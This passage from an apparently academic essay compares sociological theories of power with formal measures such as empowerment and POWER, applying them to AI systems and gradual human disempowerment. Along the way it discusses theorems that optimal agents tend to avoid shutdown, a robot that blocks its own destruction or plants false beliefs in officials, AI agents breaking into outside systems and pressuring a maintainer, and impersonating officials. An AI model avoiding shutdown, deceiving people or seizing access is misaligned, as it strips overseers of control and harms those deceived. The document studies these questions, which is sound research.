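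The complaint seems to apply directly to attainable utility and POWER, which are mathematical measures of the capacity to attain ends. Four ministers in four countries might each get their orders carried out nine times in ten. The first pays officials a bonus, the second threatens them with dismissal, the third persuades them with evidence, and the fourth reminds them of their oath of office. Each has an empowerment of 1.8 bits and an average attainable utility of 0.9. If every treasury then freezes bonuses, the first minister may lose nearly all her power while the other three lose none, and nobody could predict this difference from their identical scores.

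POWER partly addresses this because it adds up rewards over many periods. In a sufficiently detailed model of the four countries, the ministers' POWER would differ, since the first would have less money next year and the second might face a strike. But whoever built the model would have to decide how officials respond to bonuses, threats, evidence and oaths, and enter those responses as transition probabilities. The model would therefore contain the explanation Parsons wanted before anyone calculated a measure from it.

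Formal measures of power have a different purpose from Parsons's definition. A designer who wants to keep an artificial agent from gaining too much control should be as worried by an agent that bribes officials as by one that threatens them. In Parsons's narrow sense, the agent that bribes has no power because it uses money, so a limit on power in that sense would leave it free to continue. Hobbes's broad definition is better suited to limiting an agent's control, while Parsons's is better suited to finding out what that control depends on.

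### What the power-seeking theorems mean by power

Turner and colleagues used POWER to prove theorems about what artificial agents would tend to do. Philosophers have since questioned whether the theorems are about power in any sense that is worrying.

The main result is that states with more options have at least as much POWER for most reward functions. One state has more options than another if the futures an agent can choose from it include a copy of the futures it can choose from the other, perhaps after relabelling some states. "Most" is defined by taking any assignment of rewards to states, rearranging the rewards in every possible way, and counting how many of the resulting assignments favour each of the two states.

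In a simplified example, an agent can either enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers, or shut down and remain in a single state permanently. Suppose the three final states are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the agent cares mainly about the long run. Shutting down is best only when the shutdown state is worth 3, which is the case in two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the agent does better to stay on. Turner and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to argue that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjectured, without proof, that such agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

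Thorstad objects to the step from the theorem to the conjecture. An agent with more POWER is in a better position to achieve its goals, whatever they are. If it wants to save the whales, it will seek POWER to do that. The theorem doesn't imply that anyone else must lose by this, still less that humanity would lose control of its future. Thorstad also points out that POWER matches none of the three notions of disempowerment that another philosopher, Adam Bales, has identified as ones that might matter in the debate.

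He also questions counting states. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has four states and the room has two, the best of the six is in Dreamland in two-thirds of the possible rankings. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. If we accept this, the danger is easy to remove. But replying that a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike means admitting that counting states was a poor guide to what agents want.

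We can also learn little about any actual agent from the count. Thorstad values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two numbers swapped would rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person, because he learned his values rather than getting them at random. He thinks the same may hold for an agent that has learned a great deal about human morality.

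These last two arguments concern what agents will do, so they don't count against POWER as a definition. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more favourable to the theorems' conclusion. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, and tries to state it without the theorems' strong assumptions about agents and environments. But he also proves that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. Suppose the minister can move to a post that controls vaccination and water, or to one that controls tuberculosis and kitchens. Neither post includes the other, so we can't tell which gives her more power without knowing what she cares about. Tarsney expects the claim to predict more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an option that lets an agent bring about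 anything is hard to beat, whatever the agent wants.

Absolute power in this sense would be hard to describe in Parsons's or Luhmann's terms. In the theorems, the environment is a fixed set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, so people who might obey the agent or switch it off appear only as part of those probabilities. If an agent had to rely on ten officials, it could acquire every post in the ministry and still have 0 bits of power when the officials stopped expecting each other to comply.

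### Measuring the power of many people

Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to protect human power rather than seek their own, so they need a measure for whole populations. They called their first version ICCEA power, for "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous" power. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version from a list of axioms. It has four levels:

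| What it measures | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| How well a person can attain a goal *g* | *C*(*g*) = 1 if the goal is already attained, otherwise γ times the average of *C*(*g*) in the next state |
| One person's power | *I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ, added up over all possible goals |
| The present power of a population | *P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*), added up over all people |
| Long-term power | *L* = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−η*P*))^ρ], added up over present and future times *t* and averaged over possible futures |

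*C* is thus the probability of attaining a goal, reduced by γ for each period of delay. The robot has its own discount rate, γᵣ. The remaining Greek letters express value judgements. A higher ζ gives more credit for reliable options, a higher ξ gives more protection to the people with least power, a higher η gives more protection against bad periods, and a higher ρ gives more protection against bad luck.

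If we ignore delay and count only the four programmes as goals, the minister's *I* is log₂(4*p*²) with ζ set at 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham favour. This is 2 bits when *p* is 1, the same as her empowerment. When *p* is 0.5, it is 0, while her empowerment is still 1 bit. The formula treats four coin tosses as worth no more than one certainty. (The full version also counts goals that the present state already satisfies, which keeps anyone's power from falling below zero.)

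Unlike empowerment, *I* also depends on how well people choose. Heitzig and Potham calculate how many options a robot should offer someone who sometimes picks the wrong one. For ζ = 2 the number is about *e*^β − 1, where β measures how reliably the person picks what they want, so β = 2 gives about six options. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would offer as many options as it could.

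The third formula combines individuals, and it is not a plain sum. With ξ set at 1, two people who have 4 bits between them score as follows:

| Division of power | Plain sum | *P* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 bits and 2 bits | 4 | 1 |
| 3 bits and 1 bit | 4 | 0.68 |
| 4 bits and 0 bits | 4 | −0.09 |

If both start with 1 bit and one loses it, no gain to the other can make up for the loss. With ξ at 2, even unlimited gains to three others cannot make up for it. *P* partly meets Read's demand that a theory trace gains and losses to individuals, since it is calculated only from individual amounts and falls when a few people gain at the expense of the weakest.

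Agent-indexed measures also allow the total to grow. When the ten officials go from general refusal to general compliance, the minister's empowerment, measured by which programme runs, rises from 0 to 2 bits. No official loses any, because no single official could decide whether a programme ran in either case. When the others refuse, he can't carry it out alone, and when they comply, the other nine would carry it out without him. Total empowerment therefore rises by 2 bits. Parsons was right to reject the zero-sum thesis, but a variable total doesn't favour his theory over agent-indexed measures. If his theory has an advantage, it is in explaining why the total changed.

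In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest that one could also measure a group's power by asking which collective goals it could attain. The ten officials could together carry out any of the four programmes, so as a group they would have 2 bits of power even in a year when all of them refuse. This measure requires the modeller to assume that the officials can act on a common goal. Parsons also assumes, in his concept of a collectivity, that a group can act together, but he tried to explain how its members come to do so. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they have not studied how people affect each other's power, and they call for studying this with both game theory and empirical work.

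Heitzig and Potham have so far tested the metric only on small invented situations, mostly by proving what a robot would do in them. In one, a person gives the wrong command one time in ten, and the robot must decide how often to check before acting. With little discounting, it asks for one confirmation and then obeys. In another, the robot usually lets people pause it but prevents them from destroying it, because it counts the loss of its help as a permanent loss of human power. They leave tests with real people to later work, so nobody yet knows how the metric would perform in anything as complicated as a ministry.

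Heitzig and Potham do foresee one problem, which is that the robot might give people false beliefs about each other when correct ones would lead to a bad result. Suppose all ten officials expect refusal, and a robot that wants to increase the minister's power tells each of them privately that the other nine are going to comply. This is untrue when the first official hears it, but once all ten have heard and believed it, they comply, and the minister has 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham are not sure whether such behaviour would be undesirable, but they suggest discouraging it by penalizing the robot for any gap between what people believe about each other and what its own model predicts. There might be no gap to penalize here if it is measured after all ten officials believe the claim, because the claim is then true.

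## Whether AI systems can hold or obey power

The health ministry could give software many of the jobs in its chain of offices. One program might draft the minister's orders, another might close shops with unreliable fridges, and a third might run a clinic's appointments. People already credit such programs with power. Kettner (2025), in *Eight Notes on Power and Algorithms*, remarks that popular debate now treats the "power of algorithms" much as it treated the power of genes thirty years ago, with the same mixture of euphoria and doom.

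### What the theories require

The formal measures require only that some of an agent's actions affect what happens next, so even a thermostat that can reliably warm or cool a room has 1 bit of empowerment.

Weber's definition of power mentions a will, which is harder to find in a machine. Kettner admires the definition and rewords it, defining power as purposeful actors' ability to achieve something important to them by seizing the opportunities in a situation. Such an actor has to recognize an opportunity, judge how far it serves the goal, and decide to act. Kettner doesn't limit these abilities to humans, but he thinks philosophers can't yet specify what agency means for each kind of agent.

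Parsons required both parties to belong to a collectivity. Luhmann dropped this condition but still required two people with choices. *Power (Macht)* explains that the power-holder must be free to order something else and the power-subject must be free to refuse, because otherwise nobody could tell that power had led to the compliance.

| | What a power-holder needs | What a power-subject needs | Whether an AI system qualifies |
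| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal measures | Actions that affect later states | Nothing, since the formulas have no such role | Yes |
| Weber, as Kettner rewords him | Purposes, and the ability to seize opportunities | Some capacity to resist | Only if it has purposes |
| Parsons | A right to decide for a collectivity | Binding obligations as a member | Only if it can hold an office or owe a duty |
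| Luhmann | A decision that people attribute to it and that could have been different | The ability to refuse, and a sanction it wants to avoid | Disputed |

### Communication without understanding

For Luhmann, power is a kind of communication, so a program can hold power only if it can take part in communication. The sociologist Elena Esposito argues in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* that programs do take part, although they understand nothing.

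A mother who asks a ministry's chat assistant whether her baby's fever is normal after a vaccination may get an answer that fits her question exactly, though nobody at the ministry wrote it or thought of it. On the usual view, communication succeeds when some of what the sender had in mind reaches the receiver. The assistant has nothing in mind, so on this view there is no communication.

Esposito uses Luhmann's concept instead, which doesn't require the participants to share any thoughts. A reader uses an article to form her own thoughts, which will differ from the writer's, and the mother can do the same with the assistant's answer. The answer is useful to her because the program draws on the intelligence of the people who produce the text it learns from, tune its behaviour and supply the feedback that directs it. In the same way, a program can translate from Chinese although neither it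 nor its programmers know the language.

Esposito concludes that fears of machines rebelling are groundless because machines have no desires. But she takes seriously the danger that they will carry out a task in a way nobody intended. A system asked to reduce injuries at work, for example, might suggest closing every factory. If someone connected that system to the factories' controls, it could close them without desiring anything. Her argument removes one reason to fear such systems, but it doesn't show that they lack power as the formal measures define it.

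Other writers who apply Luhmann's theory to AI disagree about how far to follow Esposito. Keenan and Sokol (2023), in *Mind the Gap!*, draw on her work but keep Luhmann's view that technology doesn't communicate. They place computers in the environment of communication, along with screens and loudspeakers. Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025), in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, take a middle position. They argue that classical computer programs can't choose among possible meanings or reflect on the distinctions they use. Language models have no minds either, but they extract patterns from what people have said and reflect them back into society, so the paper classes them as neither mere tools nor thinkers.

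In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) accepts Esposito's account of how a program's output enters communication, but objects that the account doesn't explain why some outputs count as correct or justified. He argues that the people who receive an output judge whether it is correct, that only people are accountable for it, and that its practical standing depends on what people do with it. If the assistant gives the mother bad advice, a doctor may correct it and the ministry must answer for it.

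Fenoglio thinks that making a model more capable would not enable it to make commitments. Someone can make a commitment only from a position in which others can challenge what they say, sanction them, and withdraw their entitlements. Other people grant this position, so no test of a program's behaviour could establish that the program holds it. He leaves open whether future institutions could grant one to an AI system.

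His idea of a commitment is very close to Parsons's binding obligation. If he is right, no present AI system can be a power-subject in Parsons's sense. But the criterion seems too strict for power-holders in Luhmann's sense. A dictator whom nobody dares to challenge or punish still has power over everyone who obeys him to avoid prison.

### A system that passes on a decision

When the minister chooses Tuesday for vaccinations and a program sends the instruction to all 400 clinics, the clinic managers attribute the decision to her. She is the power-holder, and the program is a channel, like the post.

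The comparison with the post fits less well if the program adds something. A manager who asks it when to start may receive the answer "nine o'clock" and treat this as the ministry's decision, although no official chose it. *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action* (Schrape, 2025) draws on a tradition in the sociology of technology that regards agency as distributed between people and machines. This view describes well how the starting time came about, but a manager who wants to start at ten still needs to find an official who can change it.

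The program may also have a large influence on the minister. Suppose it proposes one of the four orders each year, and she signs its proposal nine times in ten and otherwise issues no order. If the officials always obey, the program's empowerment is 1.8 bits. The minister's is 2 bits, because she could still issue any of the four orders herself. Each calculation treats the other party's habits as part of the environment, so the two figures are not shares of a single total.

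Luhmann would attribute all the power to the minister, because the officials act on her decision and she can reject a draft without penalty. His description explains why the lorries leave when she signs, but the program's 1.8 bits are more useful for understanding why the ministry keeps choosing vaccination over clean water.

### A system whose decisions people treat as binding

The ministry might also let a program close chemists' shops. The program reads each fridge's temperature record and, if a fridge is unreliable, orders the owner to replace it within two weeks or lose her licence. If the burdens are still 20 for a new fridge and 100 for closure, she faces the same choice whether the order comes from an inspector or a program.

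She may even find the program's threat easier to believe. An inspector who would lose 90 by closing the only shop in town will probably back down, whereas a program will close it unless somebody has designed it to back down. The program therefore doesn't meet Luhmann's condition that the power-holder should want to avoid the sanction. The ministry does, because it would lose a supplier if the shop closed.

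One could reply that Luhmann, as Mile notes, required only motives that people attribute to the power-holder. People readily attribute feelings to software. Schrape recalls that some test subjects credited ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that only responded to keywords, with emotions. A shopkeeper might likewise believe that the program is reluctant to close her shop, but this belief would not help her for long if she tried to bargain with the program.

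It is simpler to treat the ministry as the power-holder and the program as occupying a place in its chain of offices. Law makes this possible because, according to *Power (Macht)*, it lets people apply the code of power in a routine, almost technical way. If a court rules that the ministry had no right to automate closures, the shopkeeper can ignore the order, even though the program has not changed.

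A legislature could go further and name the program as the deciding body. In Parsons's terms, the program would then have authority, at least formally. But if it closed the wrong shop, the owner would have to claim compensation from the ministry, because the program has no money to pay her. The program also has no career that the mistake could damage. This fits Fenoglio's view that responsibility can't be transferred to the machine.

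The owner also needs to know what the program requires her to do. Keenan and Sokol write that communication about an automated decision succeeds when people can accept or reject new information with enough confidence for the situation. Research on explaining such decisions has found that people prefer explanations that draw a contrast, such as "if your fridge had stayed below 8 degrees, you would have kept your licence". Engineers often generate these explanations with a separate model built after the fact, which may produce plausible but wrong explanations.

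Wrong explanations give the shopkeeper less reason to obey the program, because it may close her shop even if she follows its advice. But the difference may be small. If the program always closes the shops of owners who refuse, she is still better off buying the fridge unless the explanation is wrong more than four times in five. People may therefore keep obeying a system whose explanations are often wrong, simply because the penalty for disobeying is so severe.

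A correct explanation can also be too narrow, since it lets her keep the shop but not argue that 8 degrees is the wrong limit. Keenan and Sokol argue that methods that give people a list of steps towards a better outcome are one-sided, and they recommend something closer to a dialogue. Habermas's account of power supports this, because it requires that people be able to dispute an order's goals as well as find out how to satisfy the order.

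Whether people would accept automated orders as readily as an inspector's is an empirical question, and the two sociological theories require different evidence to answer it. To test for power in Luhmann's sense, a researcher could count how many owners replaced their fridges to avoid closure. To test for it in Parsons's sense, she would also have to ask the owners whether they thought the ministry was entitled to give such orders through a machine, because owners who thought it was not might still comply out of fear.

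### A system that carries out orders

A clinic may forbid its nurses to use vaccine from a fridge that has warmed above 8 degrees. A nurse can break this rule and risk a reprimand. If the fridge locks itself at that temperature, she no longer has that choice. In *Rekursive Technikentwicklung*, the German sociologist Gesa Lindemann argues that technology replaces communication as well as physical work. Here the lock replaces the rule, the nurse's decision to follow it, and the manager's threat to reprimand her.

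Zönnchen and colleagues explain that, for Luhmann, living things stay stable because their parts are loosely connected, while technology depends on strict connections between causes and effects. A device either works or doesn't, and while it works, it allows no dissent. The lock can break but can't refuse to work, so it is not a power-subject.

This shows how far Luhmann had moved from older theories of power. Mile reports his complaint that they treated the future, especially the future actions of the person subject to power, as already fixed by the past. That description fits a lock better than a nurse. If power were like mechanical causation, the ideal subject of power would be a device such as a lock, but for Luhmann nobody can have power over a device.

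An AI agent, a system that carries out a task through many steps of its own, is less like a lock, whose designer has to settle every detail in advance. If the clinic tells an agent to get every child in the district vaccinated by June, the agent chooses the dates, writes to the parents and moves appointments when a nurse falls ill. Luhmann thought that people who comply make small choices like these for a power-holder, who loses that benefit by forcing them.

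An agent may also do something other than what the clinic asked. Zönnchen and colleagues write that as technology becomes more complex, people find it harder to identify what causes its behavior. They mention Heinz von Foerster's term "non-trivial machines" for machines that behave unpredictably. Developers also train many language models to decline certain requests.

But declining a request isn't enough to make an AI agent a power-subject. When a nurse refuses an order, her manager can threaten her with a reprimand, which she weighs against her reasons for refusing. When an AI agent declines, engineers can rewrite its instructions or retrain it, which changes what it does without giving it anything to weigh.

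If a threat of shutdown made an agent do something it had previously declined to do, however, its behaviour would match what Luhmann expected of a power-subject. A researcher would need to check that the agent was responding to the threatened consequences rather than to stern wording, for example by making the same threat when the agent has good evidence that nobody can carry it out. Fenoglio would regard even a clear result as evidence of behaviour, not of an obligation.

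Fenoglio takes a similar view of agents that deal with each other. He cites research by Ashery and colleagues, who found that conventions emerged among interacting language models. He calls these conventions stable patterns rather than norms, because they can count as norms only if people accept them at some stage of oversight. On his account, an agent that directs ten others coordinates them, but the eleven do not form a chain of offices like the ministry's.

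Machines that are not power-subjects can still change the position of those who are. In the earlier example of ten officials, suppose the programme needs seven of them to comply, and each complies only once they can count on six others. If the minister replaces five officials with software that always complies, the other five can still all refuse, since each sees only five others complying. If she replaces six, each remaining official can count on six others and will comply. If she replaces seven, the programme runs whatever the last three do.

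Her empowerment is then 2 bits no matter what the officials expect of each other. Parsons and Luhmann would say she now gets her way partly without power, because most of her orders no longer go to anyone who could refuse them.

### Rankings and recommendations

Parents looking for a clinic may use a website that ranks the four nearest, and most will pick one near the top. Kettner quotes the common claim that search algorithms determine how we access information, but warns against treating all influence as power. People influence each other in everything they do together, so if all influence were power, all of society would consist of power and we would not need a separate word for power.

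Neither Parsons nor Luhmann would say the website has power over the parents, since it doesn't penalize anyone who picks the lowest-ranked clinic. Parsons's term "influence" fits if the parents trust the ranking without seeing the evidence, as they might trust a paediatrician's advice. If the website ranks clinics by how many other parents chose them, its effect resembles what Luhmann called leadership, in which people make a choice because others have made it.

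By the formal measures, the website can have little control over any one parent's choice but a great deal over how many patients each clinic gets. Suppose 60 parents in 100 choose whichever clinic the website ranks first, and the rest divide evenly among the other three. It is hard to tell from one parent's choice which clinic was ranked first, so the website's empowerment over that choice is only about 0.4 bits. The totals for 100 parents make it almost certain which clinic was first, so the website's empowerment over the totals is close to 2 bits.

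That control may give the website's owners power over the clinics. Suppose they tell a clinic manager that his clinic will drop to fourth place unless he pays for their booking system. He wants to avoid that loss, and they would also rather not spoil their ranking. This is power by Luhmann's account, at least in its earlier and broader versions. If the owners never mention the booking system, but the manager suspects that clinics without it rank lower, he may buy it for the same reason, even though nobody has communicated a threat. This case is borderline, because Luhmann thought power rests on what people anticipate as well as on what they are told. It is more clearly a case of power if the manager can show that the owners know what he suspects and rely on it.

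### Two events of 2026

In 2026, AI agents gained access to outside computer systems without seeking anyone's compliance. Luhmann's concept of power doesn't apply, because the agents didn't ask anyone to accept a decision and nobody had a chance to refuse. Parsons's concepts don't apply either, because the agents invoked no obligation and made no threat, which coercion requires.

The agents nevertheless gained options. If a system could bring about two distinguishable outcomes before a break-in and eight afterwards, its empowerment would rise from 1 bit to 3. Its attainable utility would rise for any goal that the new access served. The formal measures show a danger that a guard watching only for illegitimate orders and threats would miss. On Kettner's version of Weber, the agents also gained power if they had purposes, because they seized an opportunity and Kettner allows that resistance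 may come from things as well as people.

The same year, agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, pressed a software maintainer, who refused. (A maintainer looks after a program that others use and decides which changes to accept.) This event does involve communication and a choice. The agents may have used arguments, offers, appeals to duty or threats, but only threats would make this an attempt at power in Luhmann's sense.

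On a formal measure, this one attempt would add nothing to the agents' power, but the measure would also depend on how often such attempts might succeed. If one maintainer in twenty gave way, and each decided independently, agents that approached a hundred of them would have a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one would agree (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). A single refusal is therefore only weak evidence that such agents can't get what they want by asking.

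Parsons and Luhmann are more useful for understanding what a refusal depends on. A maintainer ordinarily has no obligation to a stranger's agent, and no court or employer will enforce its demands. If the same message came in the name of the maintainer's employer, he might act on it without questioning it, just as drivers stop for a man in a police uniform. An agent that obtained an official's account would thus gain both access to a computer and the obedience of people who had never heard of the agent, because they would follow its instructions as the official's own.

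## Loss of human influence without a power-seeking agent

The health ministry could stop depending on people even if no program ever deceived, threatened or impersonated anyone. Suppose software improves a little every year, and each year the ministry saves money by replacing staff whose work the software can now do. The programs have no goals. After twenty years the minister can vaccinate the country with hardly any nurses, drivers or clerks, and she no longer needs to consider whether such workers would go along with her plans.

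*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that whole societies could change in this way and that people could permanently lose their influence over them.

### Why economies, states and cultures have served people

The argument starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but are not guaranteed to. This is partly because people act deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems have always needed human work and thought to function.

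A commuter can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because someone wants her work. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. People therefore do most of the producing and buying.

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who wants skilled workers has to build schools, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, whose governments rely largely on income such as oil revenue. Such a government needs its taxpayers less and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

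Culture has depended on people in a cruder way. An ideology can spread while harming its believers, but if it harms them badly enough, none will be left.

Norway is an awkward case for this premise. It has earned a great deal from oil for half a century and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Governments evidently respond to their citizens for reasons other than needing them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army. Nobody has yet seen a state that needs hardly anyone, so the premise is hard to test.

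### How the need could disappear

The next premise is that AI can remove this need, which earlier machines could not do. A calculator did the arithmetic, but people still decided what to calculate. AI systems may come to do both, and competition would push firms and governments to let them. A firm that insists on human approval for each purchase will lose customers to a faster rival. Students also have less reason to train for work they expect software to do well, so employers find fewer skilled people and automate sooner.

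Wages may be a poor warning sign. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. A government that waited for wages to fall might find that most of the change had already happened.

As people become less necessary, their deliberate means of control weaken as well. Strikes achieve little if software can do the work, as do boycotts if most customers are other firms' programs. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live well but have a shrinking say in what the economy and the state do. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

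A government that protects people from the economy can gain leverage over them. Suppose the state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens can still buy what they need, but they now depend for income on a government that used to depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, since citizens' welfare now relies on the state continuing to care about them.

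None of these steps requires an AI system to seek power, or even to disobey. People and institutions need only follow their local incentives. The argument is fairly convincing about how citizens could lose leverage within one country. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the loss to be global and permanent, and think it could lead to human extinction. That would require citizens to lose leverage in every major country and nobody to manage to reverse the loss.

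### A critique from 2026

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would tolerate so much for so long. He argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the conflict that large technological changes usually provoke. He attributes this to the scenarios' reliance on systems thinking, and cites Mills and Dahrendorf, who were also involved in the disputes over Parsons.

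Jedlička's alternative rests on several social mechanisms. People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not the belief is accurate. He recalls Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to. Workers might likewise organize against software that hasn't yet replaced anybody. In his terms, a "social singularity" occurs when responses to an expected AI breakthrough become strong enough to redirect how AI is developed or used.

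Workers also have a long history of resisting new technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently. Conflict could also arise between people who grow fond of AI companions and defend them politically, and people who resent being told by a machine what to do.

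Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss strikes, boycotts and regulation, and ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They reply that pressure in one area undermines resistance in another. For example, companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising, and police with better surveillance can break up a protest before it grows. Jedlička would have to show that this reply fails.

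His historical examples show that people resist, but not that their resistance succeeds. He concedes that machine-breaking often had only a brief direct impact. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed them to write scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of dependence to disappear.

A strike at the ministry shows how both sides could be right. Suppose the minister gives in if at least 30 per cent of the ministry's work stops. Software does a share *a* of the work, and a fraction *s* of the staff strike, so the share that stops is (1 − *a*) × *s*. The strike succeeds if

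*s* ≥ 0.3 / (1 − *a*).

| Work done by software | Staff who must strike |
| --- | --- |
| None | 30% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 100% |
| 80% | Even a strike by everyone fails |

Automation may also make the staff angrier. If 20 per cent would strike at the start and 70 per cent once software does half the work, a strike would fail at the start but succeed at the halfway point. Once software does 80 per cent of the work, a strike fails even if all the staff join. So resistance could interrupt the process, as Jedlička argues, but it may come too late, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. Jedlička's point about expectations matters because people who foresee this can act while a strike would still work.

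In practice the deadline would be less sharp. A few engineers who maintain the software could stop a disproportionate amount of work, and citizens can vote against a minister whether or not she needs their labour.

Jedlička's point about differences between countries is a stronger objection to the claim that disempowerment would be global. Kulveit and colleagues expect cautious countries to fall behind, but many governments have kept expensive labour laws for decades despite cheaper competitors. But Jedlička goes too far in calling the gradual forecasts "rather unlikely". He offers no way to judge which mechanism would prevail, and he accepts that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before any revolt and that a failed revolt could strengthen those in charge.

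### A state that no longer needs services or support

Kulveit and colleagues argue from taxes, armies and labour markets rather than from a theory of power as a medium, so putting their argument in Parsons's terms is an inference. In Parsons's theory, people exchange services for the opportunity to be effective. If software can give injections, a health ministry therefore has less reason to offer a nurse a post in which anyone must act on her decisions.

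A citizen's vote, which Parsons compared to a bank deposit, also matters less. A government with an automated administration and income from AI companies is like a bank that owns a gold mine. The bank may keep its savers' accounts open out of habit or principle, but it could manage if they all withdrew their money.

AI could also overturn Parsons's argument that force coordinates too badly to run a complex society. If a government's machines could run a clinic as well as guard it, the government could coerce its citizens without losing the benefits of complex organization. It could do more than before, but by Parsons's definition it might have less power, because fewer people would be carrying out binding obligations. Someone tracking only this kind of power could miss the danger.

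Parsons would probably question the idea that people have political influence only because the state needs them. Pensioners vote and receive medical care long after they stop working, and most people think this is right. A norm like this could outlast the need for people's labour, but somebody has to teach it to each new generation. If programs come to write most of what people read, as Kulveit and colleagues think they might, we can't assume the norm will survive unchanged.

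### When refusal stops mattering

In Luhmann's theory, politics can continue as long as political communication does. Parties could still debate, parliament pass laws and the ministry issue orders, even if programs drafted the speeches, laws and orders. *Romancing the programmes* (2026) makes a similar point about organizations. It criticizes writers who treat AI only as an assistant to human decision-makers and argues that when programmes produce an organization's decisions, deciding becomes "programme-based communication". This is compatible with Esposito's view that programs can take part in communication without understanding it.

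The following point about refusal is an inference from Luhmann's account of threats. In the earlier example, the inspector hesitates to close the only chemist's shop in town because closing it would be a burden of 90 for him. If the ministry can deliver vaccine by drone, that burden might fall to 5. The shopkeeper still faces the same choice between a new fridge and closure, but the ministry now has more power over her because she can no longer count on the inspector to back down.

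If the drones improve further, the ministry may stop caring whether she stocks vaccine. It would then have no reason to give her orders, so it would have no power over her in Luhmann's sense, and she would have no influence over it. Luhmann would call her position exclusion. On this reading, gradual disempowerment could look like stricter government for some years and then like official indifference.

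Refusal has probably mattered most in armies and police forces, because a government can fall if its soldiers won't fire on a crowd. Spreen's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* uses Luhmann's theory to analyse weapons automation, and opens with his remark that where people increase control, they also increase risk. A weapon that selects its own targets may malfunction, but it will not change sides, as soldiers might when they recognize neighbours in the crowd.

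### What each person can still bring about

The agent-indexed reading has more direct support in the sources. Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowered people as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", which comes close to defining power by the outcomes a person can attain. Heitzig and Potham cite this work as a reason for designing a measure of human power. On their measure, someone who can reliably choose any one of eight ways of life has 3 bits of power. If losing her income leaves her only two, she has 1 bit.

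This works well for absolute disempowerment, but relative disempowerment is harder to capture. Suppose the state pays the same woman a generous income from its tax on AI companies, and she can now choose among sixteen ways of life. Her score rises to 4 bits, although she can no longer make the government continue the payments. A measure of long-term power would include this danger only if the modeller had already predicted that the government might stop paying.

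Voting causes a further difficulty, because a measure calculated for each person separately would show almost no loss if the government began to ignore election results. Even if ten million other voters each tossed a coin to choose between two parties, one citizen's vote would decide the result only about once in 4,000 elections. Losing that influence would hardly change the outcomes she could attain, and the same would be true of every other citizen.

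The electorate would go from choosing between two governments to choosing none, a fall from 1 bit to 0. We can capture this by scoring the electorate as a group, as Heitzig and Potham suggest one could, but then we have to assume that millions of people can act together. Jedlička disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about whether they can.

### What systems-theoretical studies of AI and politics have found

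Researchers have applied systems theory to AI and politics, but mostly to reinterpret events rather than test predictions. For instance, *The impact of artificial intelligence in society* reviews Luhmann's theory and recommends using it to analyze AI.

Polcumpally (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and global power structure*, went further by making calculations with the triple helix model, which treats innovation as the interaction of universities, industry and government. He used AI patents to represent universities, AI investment to represent industry, and an index of global power that he constructed to represent government. He then measured the uncertainty within and between the three with Shannon's entropy, which computer scientists also use to define empowerment. He concluded that European countries were most likely to lose influence, and that India, Canada, South Africa and Brazil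 had better chances of filling the gap.

Entropy describes how evenly something is spread. If four countries each hold a quarter of all AI patents, the entropy is 2 bits, and if one country holds them all, it is 0. But the figure stays the same if two countries swap places, so entropy by itself can't show which of them will lead. Data on patents and investment also don't show whose decisions other governments follow. Polcumpally's forecast therefore depends heavily on how he constructed the index of global power and is weak evidence for a Luhmannian account of how states gain or lose influence.

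Behnam Shad's *Algorithmic Hegemony* (2025) studies Germany's federal election of February 2025. He argues that AI-mediated communication is a "transversal subsystem" that works across politics, media and the economy. He does not count it as one of Luhmann's function systems because it has no code of its own. In his account, a platform shows people emotional posts, they react, and the platform learns to show them more such posts. He claims that this process shaped the election result, in which the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) came second with 20.8 per cent of the vote.

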